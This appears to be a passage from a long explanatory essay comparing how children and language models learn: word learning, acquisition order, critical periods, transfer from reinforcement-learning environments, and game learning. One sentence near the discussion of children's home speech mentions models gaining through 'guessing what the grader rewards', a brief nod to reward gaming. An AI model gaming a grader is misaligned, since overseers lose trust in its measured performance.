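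Frank's evidence has two main limits. First, it comes from how well one formula fits the records, not from an experiment that changed how children learn. Second, parents reported what their children said, which depends on the ability to speak as well as on knowing words. A child may have understood "spoon" and "shoe" for months and begin saying both within a week because their control of their mouth has improved. That would look like faster word learning. Language models don't have this problem because they don't need to control a mouth to produce words.

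A second comparison relies less on parents' reports. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to match words to pictures using 2,441 hours of head-camera video from 48 children, equivalent to about seven months of one child's waking life. The best model chose the right picture out of four 82 per cent of the time. Parents' reports suggest that one-year-olds know few of these words, despite having had more hours of experience than the model, but that their knowledge then grows much more steeply than the model's did. On a harder vocabulary test, which children aged 5 to 12 took themselves, the children's scores again rose far more steeply.

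The models' early lead comes partly from their image-processing component, which had already trained on 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Models that learned to see only from the children's video did much worse. Many words in the harder test also never occurred in the recordings. Still, both comparisons support the same conclusion, and direct testing makes it less likely that the steep rise in children reflects only learning to talk.

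### Which words come first

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tested whether models learn words in the same order as children. They trained four kinds of network on books and Wikipedia and tracked 611 words that young children commonly learn. A network counted as having learned a word once its error on that word had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest level it would reach. For children, the age of learning was the age at which half of them said the word.

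How often a word occurred explained between 91 and 94 per cent of the variation in when the networks learned it, compared with 1 per cent in children. Part of the reason is that words such as "the" are extremely common but children start saying them late. Children also learned words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness made no difference to the networks. English-speaking children learn nouns before verbs and adjectives on average, while GPT-2 learned nouns later than both.

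The one resemblance was that children and most of the networks were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences. The networks learned only from text, so the reason may be that long sentences make it harder to work out how a word is used. Why children learn concrete nouns early needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that they can see and handle what the words refer to.

*Baby Scale* tested models trained on speech from children's homes, which is closer to what toddlers hear than books and Wikipedia are. These models were no better than word frequency at predicting when children learn a word. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) found that the order in which such models learned words did not improve the predictions either, after they accounted for frequency, concreteness and type of word. They also trained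 models on individual children's recordings and tested whether each model could identify the words its own child said. Counting how often each word occurred worked slightly better.

### Grammar and reasoning

Children and language models appear to learn some grammar in the same order. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compared 48 GPT-2 models trained in English with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". The models were tested on whether they made verbs agree with their subjects in the same three kinds of sentence. The order matched the children's in 46 of the 48 models, compared with about eight expected by chance.

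However, the models had not learned the same thing. In "The dogs that the boy sees bark", the verb "bark" has to agree with "dogs", although "boy" is nearer. On relative clauses like this, where the nearer noun gives the wrong answer, the models did no better than chance. They had passed the third stage with a shortcut that works whenever both nouns are singular or both are plural. A larger GPT-2 trained on about 200 times as much text got over 75 per cent of the difficult cases right.

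The models also did not finish one stage before starting the next. Nearly all their scores began to rise within the first few hundred training steps, but some rose faster than others. It is hard to know whether this is also true of children, because researchers cannot test them as often.

Language models tend to learn things in a similar order to each other. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that different networks learn grammatical patterns in a consistent order, relying first on nearby words and only later on word order and sentence structure. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models from four families on 91 small tasks during training. The average correlation between two models' learning orders was 0.81, where 1 means the same order.

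That common order does not look much like the order in which children learn. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on strings of letters and picking out facts from a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. Tasks that combined two others mostly came after both. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires adding the right ending and then capitalizing the word.

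The order can also depend on the text. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues found in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) that models trained on a broad mix of English text settled on correct word endings after 1 to 10 billion tokens, but their internal representations of the words kept shifting until after 100 billion. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that knowledge of what verbs mean developed well ahead of grammar in models trained on speech to children, while the two developed together in models trained on written text. The studies measured meaning differently, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to identify a single natural order in which networks learn.

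For physical and social reasoning, there is better evidence about which abilities finished models have than about the order in which they acquired them. Babies expect a hidden object to go on existing long before they can reason about abstract rules. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested more than 200 models that take images as well as text. The models did worse on the basic abilities that children develop early than on more advanced ones, and increasing a model's size helped less with the basic ones. People rarely write down that a cup still exists when it is behind a box, which may be why a model that learns mainly from text and captions does worse on this than on a school subject.

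### Is there an age after which it is too late?

Timing matters a great deal in human development, as shown by the deaf adults who were exposed to their first language late. A critical period is a stretch of early life when a learner needs a certain kind of experience, because the same experience helps much less later. It could come from a biological change in the brain, or from early learning that makes the brain harder to change. Neural networks can help tell these explanations apart because they don't mature unless someone builds that in.

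A critical period can arise from learning alone. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures, similar to what a child with cataracts sees, and then switched to clear ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, however long they trained on clear pictures afterwards. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting damage, probably because these contain the same edges and textures as upright ones.

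Language models gave a different result when Constantinescu and colleagues (2024) trained them on one language and introduced a second at different points. Starting later did not make the second language harder for the models to learn, although it does for people. The models also forgot much of their first language when they stopped training on it, whereas people who emigrate as adults usually keep theirs. They behaved more like people when the researchers added a penalty, partway through training, for changing the weights that mattered most to the first language. These results fit the idea that the human critical period for language depends on a biological loss of flexibility, but they don't prove it, since some other kind of learner might lose flexibility through experience.

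A model's first language can still affect how it learns a second. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) describes models trained on another language and then on English, using text written as speech sounds. Their English grammar differed by first language during training, and the differences lasted until near the end. This is closer to a foreign accent than to a critical period, because every model started English at the same stage.

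### Getting worse before getting better

Children sometimes lose an ability for a while. A child who has been saying "went" may start saying "goed", and later go back to "went". The usual explanation is that the child first memorises "went" as a separate word, then discovers the rule for adding "-ed" and applies it too widely, and finally learns which verbs are exceptions. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, although the dip is shallow. Marcus and colleagues (1992) found such errors in only a few per cent of the irregular past tenses that children produced.

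Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) trained an early neural network to produce past tenses without giving it any explicit rule. Like children, it began making mistakes on irregular verbs it had previously got right. But they had trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then suddenly added hundreds more, most of them regular. Critics objected that this abrupt change in the input, which children don't experience, caused the drop in accuracy.

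Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) avoid that objection in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, a study from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They simulated a small robot with wheels, an arm and a camera. Each command combined one of six actions, one of six colours and one of five objects, such as "push left blue dumbbell". The robot trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. It received rewards for obeying and for actions with surprising results, the second of which the researchers describe as curiosity.

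After 60,000 rounds of training, robots given a curiosity reward carried out 85 per cent of the commands they had never trained on. Robots without the reward carried out 41 per cent, and took twice as long to reach 81 per cent. The robots succeeded at the trained commands well before the new ones. Tinker and colleagues compare this to young children, who may use a verb only in familiar phrases before they combine it freely with other words.

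In the U-shape experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so a robot told to watch the magenta pillar earned its reward by going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots got better at the swapped commands, then worse, then better than before. When the researchers left the commands as they were, all ten robots improved steadily.

The robots' internal representations suggest why. They had little structure early in training. Halfway through, one robot's representation of "watch magenta pillar" had grouped with those of the other "watch" commands, as if the exception followed the general pattern. By the end of training, it had moved to the "be near" group. This is close to the standard account of why children say "goed", and it happened without any sudden change in the commands.

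The resemblance has limits. The robots' final success on the swapped commands ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, whereas practically all children master "went". "Went" is one of the most common verbs in English, while each swapped command was one among many. The robots had no carer to talk to, and 60,000 rounds is a lot of practice for 180 short commands. Still, the experiment shows that a learner can produce the dip simply by finding a pattern that covers almost everything and then having to learn the exceptions.

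### What would show a common cause

A child and a model may learn things in the same order because hardly any other order is possible. Almost any learner will manage simple sentences before sentences that contain other sentences, and common patterns before rare ones. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that their three stages may differ in both complexity and frequency, and that they cannot tell which determined the order.

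The result also depends on how researchers translate a model's output into something comparable with human behaviour. Shah and colleagues call this a linking hypothesis, and warn that a close match under one hypothesis can weaken or disappear under another. For example, the common order in Liu and colleagues' study held when a task counted as learned at a fixed level of accuracy, but not when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score.

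Researchers can find out what sets the order by changing the training, as Shah and colleagues recommend. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of puzzles in which the harder one built on the answer to the easier one. When the harder puzzle came up only slightly more often, the networks learned the easier one first. When it came up five times as often, they mostly learned the harder one first, apparently by finding a direct route to its answer. The type of network was the same in both cases, so the mix of tasks determined the order. Researchers who find that a model and a child learn in the same order therefore need to check whether the two had similar mixes of tasks.

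Adoption sometimes rearranges a child's life like this, which researchers can't do themselves. Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2007) studied preschool children whom American families had adopted from China, and who were starting English several years later than usual. Their first English words were mostly nouns, as babies' are, with few verbs or function words, so the early preference for nouns can't come only from an immature brain. These children also learned faster than babies do, as Frank's account would predict, but that could be because their brains were more mature or because learning a first language had taught them how to learn.

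The equivalent experiment on models would start from Frank's GPT-2 and make one change at a time. One version could grow during training, and another could practice learning new words from a few examples. If only one of these changes raised *κ* well above 1, that would be a reason to look for the same cause in children.

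## Does narrow training give only narrow ability?

The mix of tasks in training affects both the order in which a model learns those tasks and how well it does on others. Whether the mix is broad or narrow depends on what we count. Pretraining text covers nearly everything people write about, so its range of subjects is far broader than any person's experience. But almost all of it records what other people did and thought, so a model may process thousands of accounts of burnt cakes without ever having set an oven too high itself.

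Reinforcement learning exposes a model to some consequences of its own output, since its score depends on what it has just produced. The range of tasks is much smaller, though, because trainers have to score huge numbers of attempts with little effort, and the easiest way is to have a program check the answers. Nobody has an equally easy way to score a eulogy or a plan for running a school. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments with answers a program can check, including Sudoku and sorting lists of numbers. For an integration exercise, the program picks a function, calculates its derivative and gives the derivative to the model, which has to work back to the original function. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, found that those for language models are heavily concentrated on deduction and inference.

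### Learning from one's own experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that models should learn mostly from what they do themselves. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They credit human data with making language models so general, but they think relying on it limits what models can learn, because a system that imitates people can't learn what nobody has found out yet. They also think progress from human data alone is already slowing (TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because as a system improves, it can attempt harder things and learn from the results.

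"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, as one example. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. For goals that are harder to check, the paper suggests rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results.

This argument is about how good a system can get, and it doesn't show that what the system learns will be broad. AlphaZero, which Silver's team also built, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. But a separate copy had to learn each game from scratch, and each copy could play only that game. A model's own experience can be much narrower than the text it learned from.

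### Ten thousand hours or a hundred

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve short, well-defined problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every contest problem ever set and on generated variations of those problems.

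The comparison doesn't show that long practice does harm. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours was probably unusually able to begin with, and that alone could explain the better career. Sutskever more or less says so when he credits this student with having "it". A fair test would give equally able students different amounts of practice.

He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests and still made strange mistakes in practical work, such as fixing one bug by introducing a second, then fixing the second by bringing back the first. He suggested that RL might make models too single-minded. He also suspected that the choice of training tasks contributed. Developers used all the text they could get in pretraining, but in RL they have to decide what to include. Because they want good test results on the day of release, they may build tasks that resemble the tests, perhaps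 without meaning to. This was a guess based on what he had heard about other companies. Training on such tasks would also matter much less if models generalised well, because it would then improve their other work too.

RL works only if the model sometimes gets a task right, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Developers therefore pay experts to demonstrate the work, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Patel estimates that this takes hundreds of experts or more for each skill. He points to job advertisements for people to write realistic reports on company mergers, or to turn old documents into polished Word files, which a person can learn to do without millions of exercises.

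The advertisements show what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs. Patel's other evidence is that companies that fall behind catch up within months. He argues that they can because data is easy to copy from a rival model's output, while training tricks are not. This gives his argument some support, but tricks also spread, because researchers publish their methods and change employers.

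Amodei, who was at OpenAI when it built its first GPT models, cited their history to Patel as a reason to expect broader generalisation from RL. OpenAI trained GPT-1, in 2018, on about a billion words of fiction, and by Amodei's account it generalised poorly to other kinds of text. A year later, the company trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalise. Amodei remembers typing in a list of house prices and floor areas and seeing the model continue the pattern, a rough linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. He thinks RL is going the same way. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of task. He also says that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models at tasks without checkable answers.

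GPT-2 was about 13 times the size of GPT-1 and trained on much more text, so the breadth of its training can't explain all of the improvement. But if Amodei is right, ability on unfamiliar tasks should rise steeply as RL tasks become more varied. If Sutskever is right, it should rise slowly, and developers will have to keep building new environments for new kinds of work.

### From mathematics to other subjects

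Researchers have tested transfer most often with mathematics because its answers are easy to check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluates models from several families, all fine-tuned for mathematics, on other subjects such as science, coding and conversation. Models trained with RL usually improved on these subjects too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse. The same difference appeared in a controlled comparison that used only mathematics problems for both kinds of training. A likely reason is that RL strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, while imitation pulls it towards text that someone else wrote.

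Other researchers saw less transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports steady gains across mathematics, from school problems to competitions, but hardly any on code or science. Larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models with 3 and 4 billion parameters kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and coding after RL on mathematics. Apart from the logic puzzle, the two papers' results are similar, although one describes them as "negligible transfer" and the other as "robust generalization".

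Training a model on mathematics seems to improve its coding, and vice versa. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found gains in both directions and, after looking at which problems had improved, attributed them to better general reasoning, such as keeping track of earlier steps. If the gains came from shared subject matter, training on mathematics should mainly have helped with coding problems that involve algebra or counting. However, contest mathematics and contest programming are similar, so the skills did not have to transfer far.

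Even within mathematics, transfer has limits. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on problems from the two easiest of five difficulty levels raised a model's scores on the third. The model had solved only 3 per cent of problems at the fifth level, and training on all four lower levels did not reliably change that. This fits Patel's point that RL needs some success to start from.

### Practice in one environment

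Most work takes a series of actions, unlike contest problems, which take one answer each. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each model in one of five text environments, and tested them in all five. The tasks were shopping online (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in the game Minecraft (TextCraft), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and finding a way around a grid (BabyAI). The table gives the changes for the larger model, in percentage points.

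| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points on the tasks it had trained on and about 3 on other tasks. The smaller model gained 51 points on the tasks it had trained on and 3 on others. The largest transfer was from answering questions with a search engine to shopping, where the larger model's score rose from 29 to 47 per cent. Both tasks depend on choosing good search terms and picking out what matters from the results.

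The worst case was also in shopping, where the larger model's score fell from 29 to 10 per cent after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. A person who had always cooked from meal kits might have similar trouble in a supermarket.

Skills transferred very well within a single environment. Practice on only the easier shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17 to 78 per cent. The models also forgot little, in contrast to the catastrophic forgetting that Buckman listed as a difference between models and people. When a model that had learned to shop went on to learn crafting, its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

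Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, did a similar experiment at Meta and found that performance in other environments mostly fell. They started from two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained each in one environment at a time. The environments included WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. Of the 18 scores they report for environments other than the one just trained on, 16 fell. Training on Sokoban, for example, cut one model's success at shopping from 34 to 15 per cent. That model had only just learned to shop, in a short round of RL, so it may have barely acquired the skill.

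They also trained the Sokoban models for twice as long. This is close to a fair version of Sutskever's comparison, because the short and long training started from the same model. The improvement at Sokoban rose from 36 points to 68. Results outside Sokoban became slightly worse, but the Sokoban models still ranked first or second among the models trained in different environments. The longer training therefore harmed those results less than a bad choice of environment did.

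ALFWorld, a realistic environment with kitchens and cupboards, preserved other abilities worst, while the abstract Sokoban did fairly well, so a realistic environment was not necessarily a good choice. Liu and colleagues suspect that a good environment makes the model sift a lot of information and plan many steps ahead. Four environments are too few to establish that, so they tested part of the idea directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. They tried this in three environments with the second starting model, and average success elsewhere was 6, 7 and 33 per cent higher than without the details. Having to ignore irrelevant details apparently makes a model rely less on the quirks of one environment.

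### Adding variety

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to extend RL: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with new rules. Amodei's argument depends mainly on new environments. To test it, researchers have to keep the total amount of training the same as they add environments, since otherwise any improvement could come from the extra training instead of the variety.

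He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made the most careful attempt. When they varied the number of environments or tasks, every run used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment and eight attempts at each. They measured error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the success rate on new tasks, and fitted a formula much like a scaling law for pretraining:

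L = L∞ + K/D^α

*D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, *L∞* is the error that remains however large *D* gets, and *K* and *α* are fitted constants. For an 8-billion-parameter model working on mathematics and code, *α* was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed 25 per cent of the removable error, doubling the tasks 16 per cent and doubling the attempts 7 per cent. This ranking held in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject. When there were few environments, adding tasks gave almost no improvement.

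The kind of new environment matters too. A new environment can have different tools and rules around the same material, or new material altogether, such as a different app or collection of code. A study by He and colleagues compared the two in software engineering, with 64 environments in each case. Models trained on 64 versions of one code collection succeeded at 18 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar collections, compared with 26 per cent for models trained on eight versions of each of eight collections.

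Several smaller comparisons agree that variety helps:

- Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had stopped improving much with its original RL, on all 400 of their environments. Its average on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing the original training gained 0.5 points with over three times the computing power. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so variety was not the only difference. But in separate runs with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, larger sets gave better results on 50 environments the model had never trained on.
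- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 problems of one kind with 20,000 spread over four kinds of coding exercise. The mixed set led to better scores in mathematics.
- *Forge* (2026) used ten kinds of optimisation problem instead of three, with less than a third as much data for each. The average score on other subjects was 53.6 instead of 53.0, which is a very small difference.
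- *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models got better at using unfamiliar software tools as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. The gain from the last step was smaller, but that step added only ten environments.

More varied training helps in robotics too. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training a simulated robot with one or four objects made it worse at handling new ones, while training with eight made it better. *RynnValue* (2026) describes models that judge how close a robot is to finishing its task. Their errors fell steadily as the number of training tasks grew, but adding more recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping.

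Varied solutions can matter as much as varied problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained models to imitate different sets of worked solutions, then gave them all the same RL training. The model that had imitated more varied solutions did better in environments that were included in the RL training but not in the worked solutions. It solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems there when given eight tries at each.

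More variety in training does not always help, however. For *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments, all visual puzzles or games, and kept 30 for testing. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the other 170 raised its success rate on one-step test tasks from 13.8 to 17.6 per cent but lowered its score on multi-step tasks from 9.5 to 8.3. Training on just 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities and avoid conflicts, raised the scores to 21.0 and 12.2. Two environments conflict when the weight changes that improve the model at one make it worse at the other. When the researchers chose environments without checking for conflicts, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

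All these runs used 7,680 training samples, which comes to 256 per environment with 30 environments but only about 45 with 170. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger set may have given the model too little practice in each environment. Conflicts between environments were also much milder when they converted the same puzzles from pictures to text. Training one model on a mixture of environments, instead of a separate model on each, lowered average scores by 11 per cent with pictures but only 1 per cent with text.

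So Amodei is right that varied RL generalises better than narrow RL, but the improvement is gradual. Under He and colleagues' formula, halving the removable error takes about five times as many collections of code or apps, and these experiments show no sign of a point after which models can handle any new task. That is closer to what Sutskever would expect. But most of the models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-2 owed some of its success to its size. The companies with the largest models train them on far more varied tasks and publish little about the effect of each addition, so Amodei may be describing something that outside researchers can't yet reproduce.

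### One child's home or eighteen

Variety might help by forcing a model to learn something general, as Amodei hopes, or just by making it more likely that the training included something similar to the test. An October 2026 experiment by Feng and Frank with speech from children's homes shows how hard it can be to tell which explanation is right.

They trained 144 small GPT-2 models, each on 100,000 words from the home of one of 16 children, and tested every model on new recordings from all the homes. Each model had mostly learned how one family talks. It predicted speech from its own child's home better by an average of 0.77 bits per word, equivalent to giving every word 1.7 times the probability. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from the 6 per cent of test words missing from the model's training text, which include names and words peculiar to one household. A program that only counts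 short sequences of words produced much the same pattern of similarity between homes.

Feng and Frank then kept the total at 100,000 words and drew them from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Going from one child to 18 improved prediction of a mixture of all the children's recordings by about 0.36 bits per word. But the number of children made no clear difference on a grammar test, and a repeat with 250,000 words gave mixed results. The similarity in word frequencies between the training text and the test text explained 93 per cent of the variation in prediction, while the number of children explained 67 per cent. Adding children helped mainly because it made the training text more like the test text.

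The same could be true of RL. A model trained on eight collections of code is more likely to have trained on something like the test collection than a model trained on one. The largest transfer Xi and colleagues found was between two tasks that both involve searching, which also suggests that similarity matters a lot. If variety helps mainly in this way, adding environments fills gaps one at a time, as Patel describes. Researchers could test this by measuring how much each test differs from the most similar training environment and checking whether variety still helps on the tests that differ most. They would also need to rule out gains from tricks that work in every environment, such as guessing what the grader rewards.

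### People who practise one thing

The contrast with people depends on how well human practice transfers, and it has tended to transfer poorly. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student of average ability who practised repeating strings of digits for about an hour a day, several days a week. After more than 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, the longest string he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79.

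He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the researchers gave him strings that did not fit the method, he fell back almost to his original level. When they tested him with letters after three months of practice, he recalled about six consonants, no more than an ordinary person. Chi's young chess players likewise had an excellent memory for chess positions but not for digits.

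Brain-training programs try to produce wider benefits, with little success. In *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people practise reasoning, memory and attention exercises online for six weeks. They got better at the exercises but showed no sign of transfer to other tests, even closely related ones. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled results from 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved on similar memory tasks, at least for a while, but showed no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with groups that had done some other activity.

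By this standard, a model that gains 41 points on what it practised and 3 on everything else is not unusually narrow. The student who practised contest programming for 10,000 hours would also be a normal human expert. A clearer difference is that people seem to lose less of their other abilities when they practise one skill. Practising with digits did not worsen the runner's memory for letters, while many of the models in Liu's experiment got worse at things they had not been practising.

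Broad training seems to give people broader ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of over 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence-test scores by 1 to 5 points. A school year covers many subjects and takes around a thousand hours, so the gain is gradual for people too. Schooling is probably the nearest human equivalent of what Amodei wants from RL.

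### Children in a small world

Young children are harder to explain this way. Sutskever's memory of recognising cars at five suggests that they can learn a lot from a life spent mostly at home. Feng and Frank similarly note that each child hears a small sample of language, full of one household's names and habits, and still learns to understand people elsewhere.

There is even some evidence that very narrow training can have broad effects at this age. Smith and colleagues (2002) taught small groups of 17-month-olds made-up names for four kinds of object in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Objects with the same name always had the same shape, but differed in colour and material. Afterwards, when the children heard a new name for some other object, they applied it to things of the same shape, as older children do. Over those weeks they also learned more names for objects at home than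 children who had not had the sessions. They had apparently learned that things with the same name have the same shape, which is true in English for most of the things in a toddler's house. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the runner's digit practice had no comparably broad effect.

This supports Sutskever's claim that people can generalise from little variety, at least early in life, but it doesn't settle why. The children may have a better way of learning, or they may have inherited a readiness to notice shape. Their experience may also be more varied than a list of places and objects suggests. A toddler who spends all day in one kitchen sees the same cup from hundreds of angles, in different light, full and empty, and can change the view by picking it up. Liu and colleagues supplied a little of this kind of variety by hand when they added the colour of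 a wall to a model's training.

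## How well do people and models learn an unfamiliar task?

A toddler who applies a new word to everything of the same shape may be unusually good at learning, or may already know something that helps. New games make it easier to tell these explanations apart. Neither a person nor a model starts out knowing the rules, and researchers can count how many moves or attempts each needs. They can also redraw a game without changing its rules, so that some of what players already know no longer helps.

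Improvement on a familiar task is weaker evidence of learning. A model that gets better at repairing software over ten attempts may have learned from those attempts, or it may have recalled something from pretraining. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses games whose rules go against common sense. In one, an office worker wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing.

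### What players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed a simple video game to hide different kinds of visual information. In some versions, ladders and spikes no longer looked like ladders and spikes. In others, objects were hard to pick out, or things that behaved alike looked different. The rules stayed the same, but people could take over 20 minutes to finish instead of 2. The expectations that mattered most were very general, such as that objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike.

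Most of the changes made little difference to a program that learned the game by reinforcement learning, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders for the changes to disrupt.

Familiar appearances therefore made people about ten times faster at this game. That weakens Sutskever's argument that people must have a better way of learning because they learn new subjects so quickly. The game was new to the players, but they learned it quickly largely because they could use what they already knew. The experiment can't show whether that knowledge came from evolution or from years of handling objects. People's speed without familiar appearances also still needs explaining, because 20 minutes is not long to learn a game with so few clues.

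### Giving a program the same concepts

Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite. Instead of taking knowledge away from people, they gave it to a program, which they called EMPA. It starts out with the concepts of objects, of contact between objects, and of other characters with goals. It does not know which rules apply in a particular game, so it considers many possible sets of rules and updates their probabilities after each move:

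P(rules | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)

The last term is the prior. If a yellow square vanishes when the player touches it, rules under which yellow squares vanish on contact become more probable. The program explores by approaching objects whose behaviour it can't yet predict, and plans by simulating possible moves under the most probable rules. It learned 90 games in the style of early Atari titles about as fast as people did, within minutes of play.

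This is good evidence that the right prior is enough to learn as fast as people do, since the program updates its beliefs using ordinary probability theory. However, the researchers had written the games in a special description language, and the program had built-in information about the kinds of rule that language allows. A person has to consider that a game might work in an entirely different way. Writing such concepts by hand is also practical only for a narrow family of games.

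### Practising inside a learned model

A network can instead learn its own model of how a game works, which researchers call a world model. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, was one of the most successful programs of this kind. It compresses the current screen into a list of numbers and learns to predict how a move will change those numbers, how many points the move will earn and how promising the resulting position is.

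Before each real move, the program tries out several sequences of moves inside its world model. It also re-searches positions stored from earlier play with the improved model and trains on the results. It can therefore get a lot of practice from a few real games.

In a standard test with 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 played each game for 100,000 moves, or about two hours. Measured relative to human players who had also practised for about two hours, its mean score was above the human level, but a few games raise that mean a lot. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the program scored many times higher than the human. In Private Eye, where the player searches a town for clues, it scored around 100 points, while the human scored nearly 70,000. Imagined practice can't help much with parts of a game the program has never reached.

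Whether imagined practice should count as experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to limit wear on a real robot can ignore it, but a comparison with human learning should include it, because people can hardly rehearse a move in their heads thousands of times. The same problem came up with the models that replayed each day's speech at night.

### How many moves until the first win?

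In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches with language models and people on the same games. The human players were 32 adults who learned the games in a brain scanner. Everything in the games appeared as plain coloured squares, so players had to find out by trial and error what each colour did. Each person played six games of nine levels, for 60 seconds per level.

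The eight language models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, were reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They received the positions and colours as text, along with a general description of such games and some hints about finding rules. They learned each game in context, from an input that contained all their earlier observations, moves and reasoning.

The researchers counted the moves each player needed for its first win on a level, then measured how far the distribution of these counts was from the human distribution on a logarithmic scale. The distance was 0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.49 for EMPA, and 3.22 for EfficientZero V2, because EfficientZero V2 needed far more play before it won. A model that starts with broad knowledge from pretraining can evidently learn a new game's rules in roughly as many moves as a person, without hand-coded concepts.

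But counting moves to the first win leaves out the levels a player never won. People won 75 per cent of their levels, while the language models won between 11 and 65 per cent. These figures are also hard to compare, because people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, and a model had to win a level twice before it could see the next one.

The study also found that the language models' internal representations predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than those of the programs trained by reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that people and language models learn in the same way, because the predictions were nearly as good after the researchers removed 90 per cent of the game history from the models' input. The similarity seems to be in how people and language models represent the current state of the game.

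### The best student and the average student

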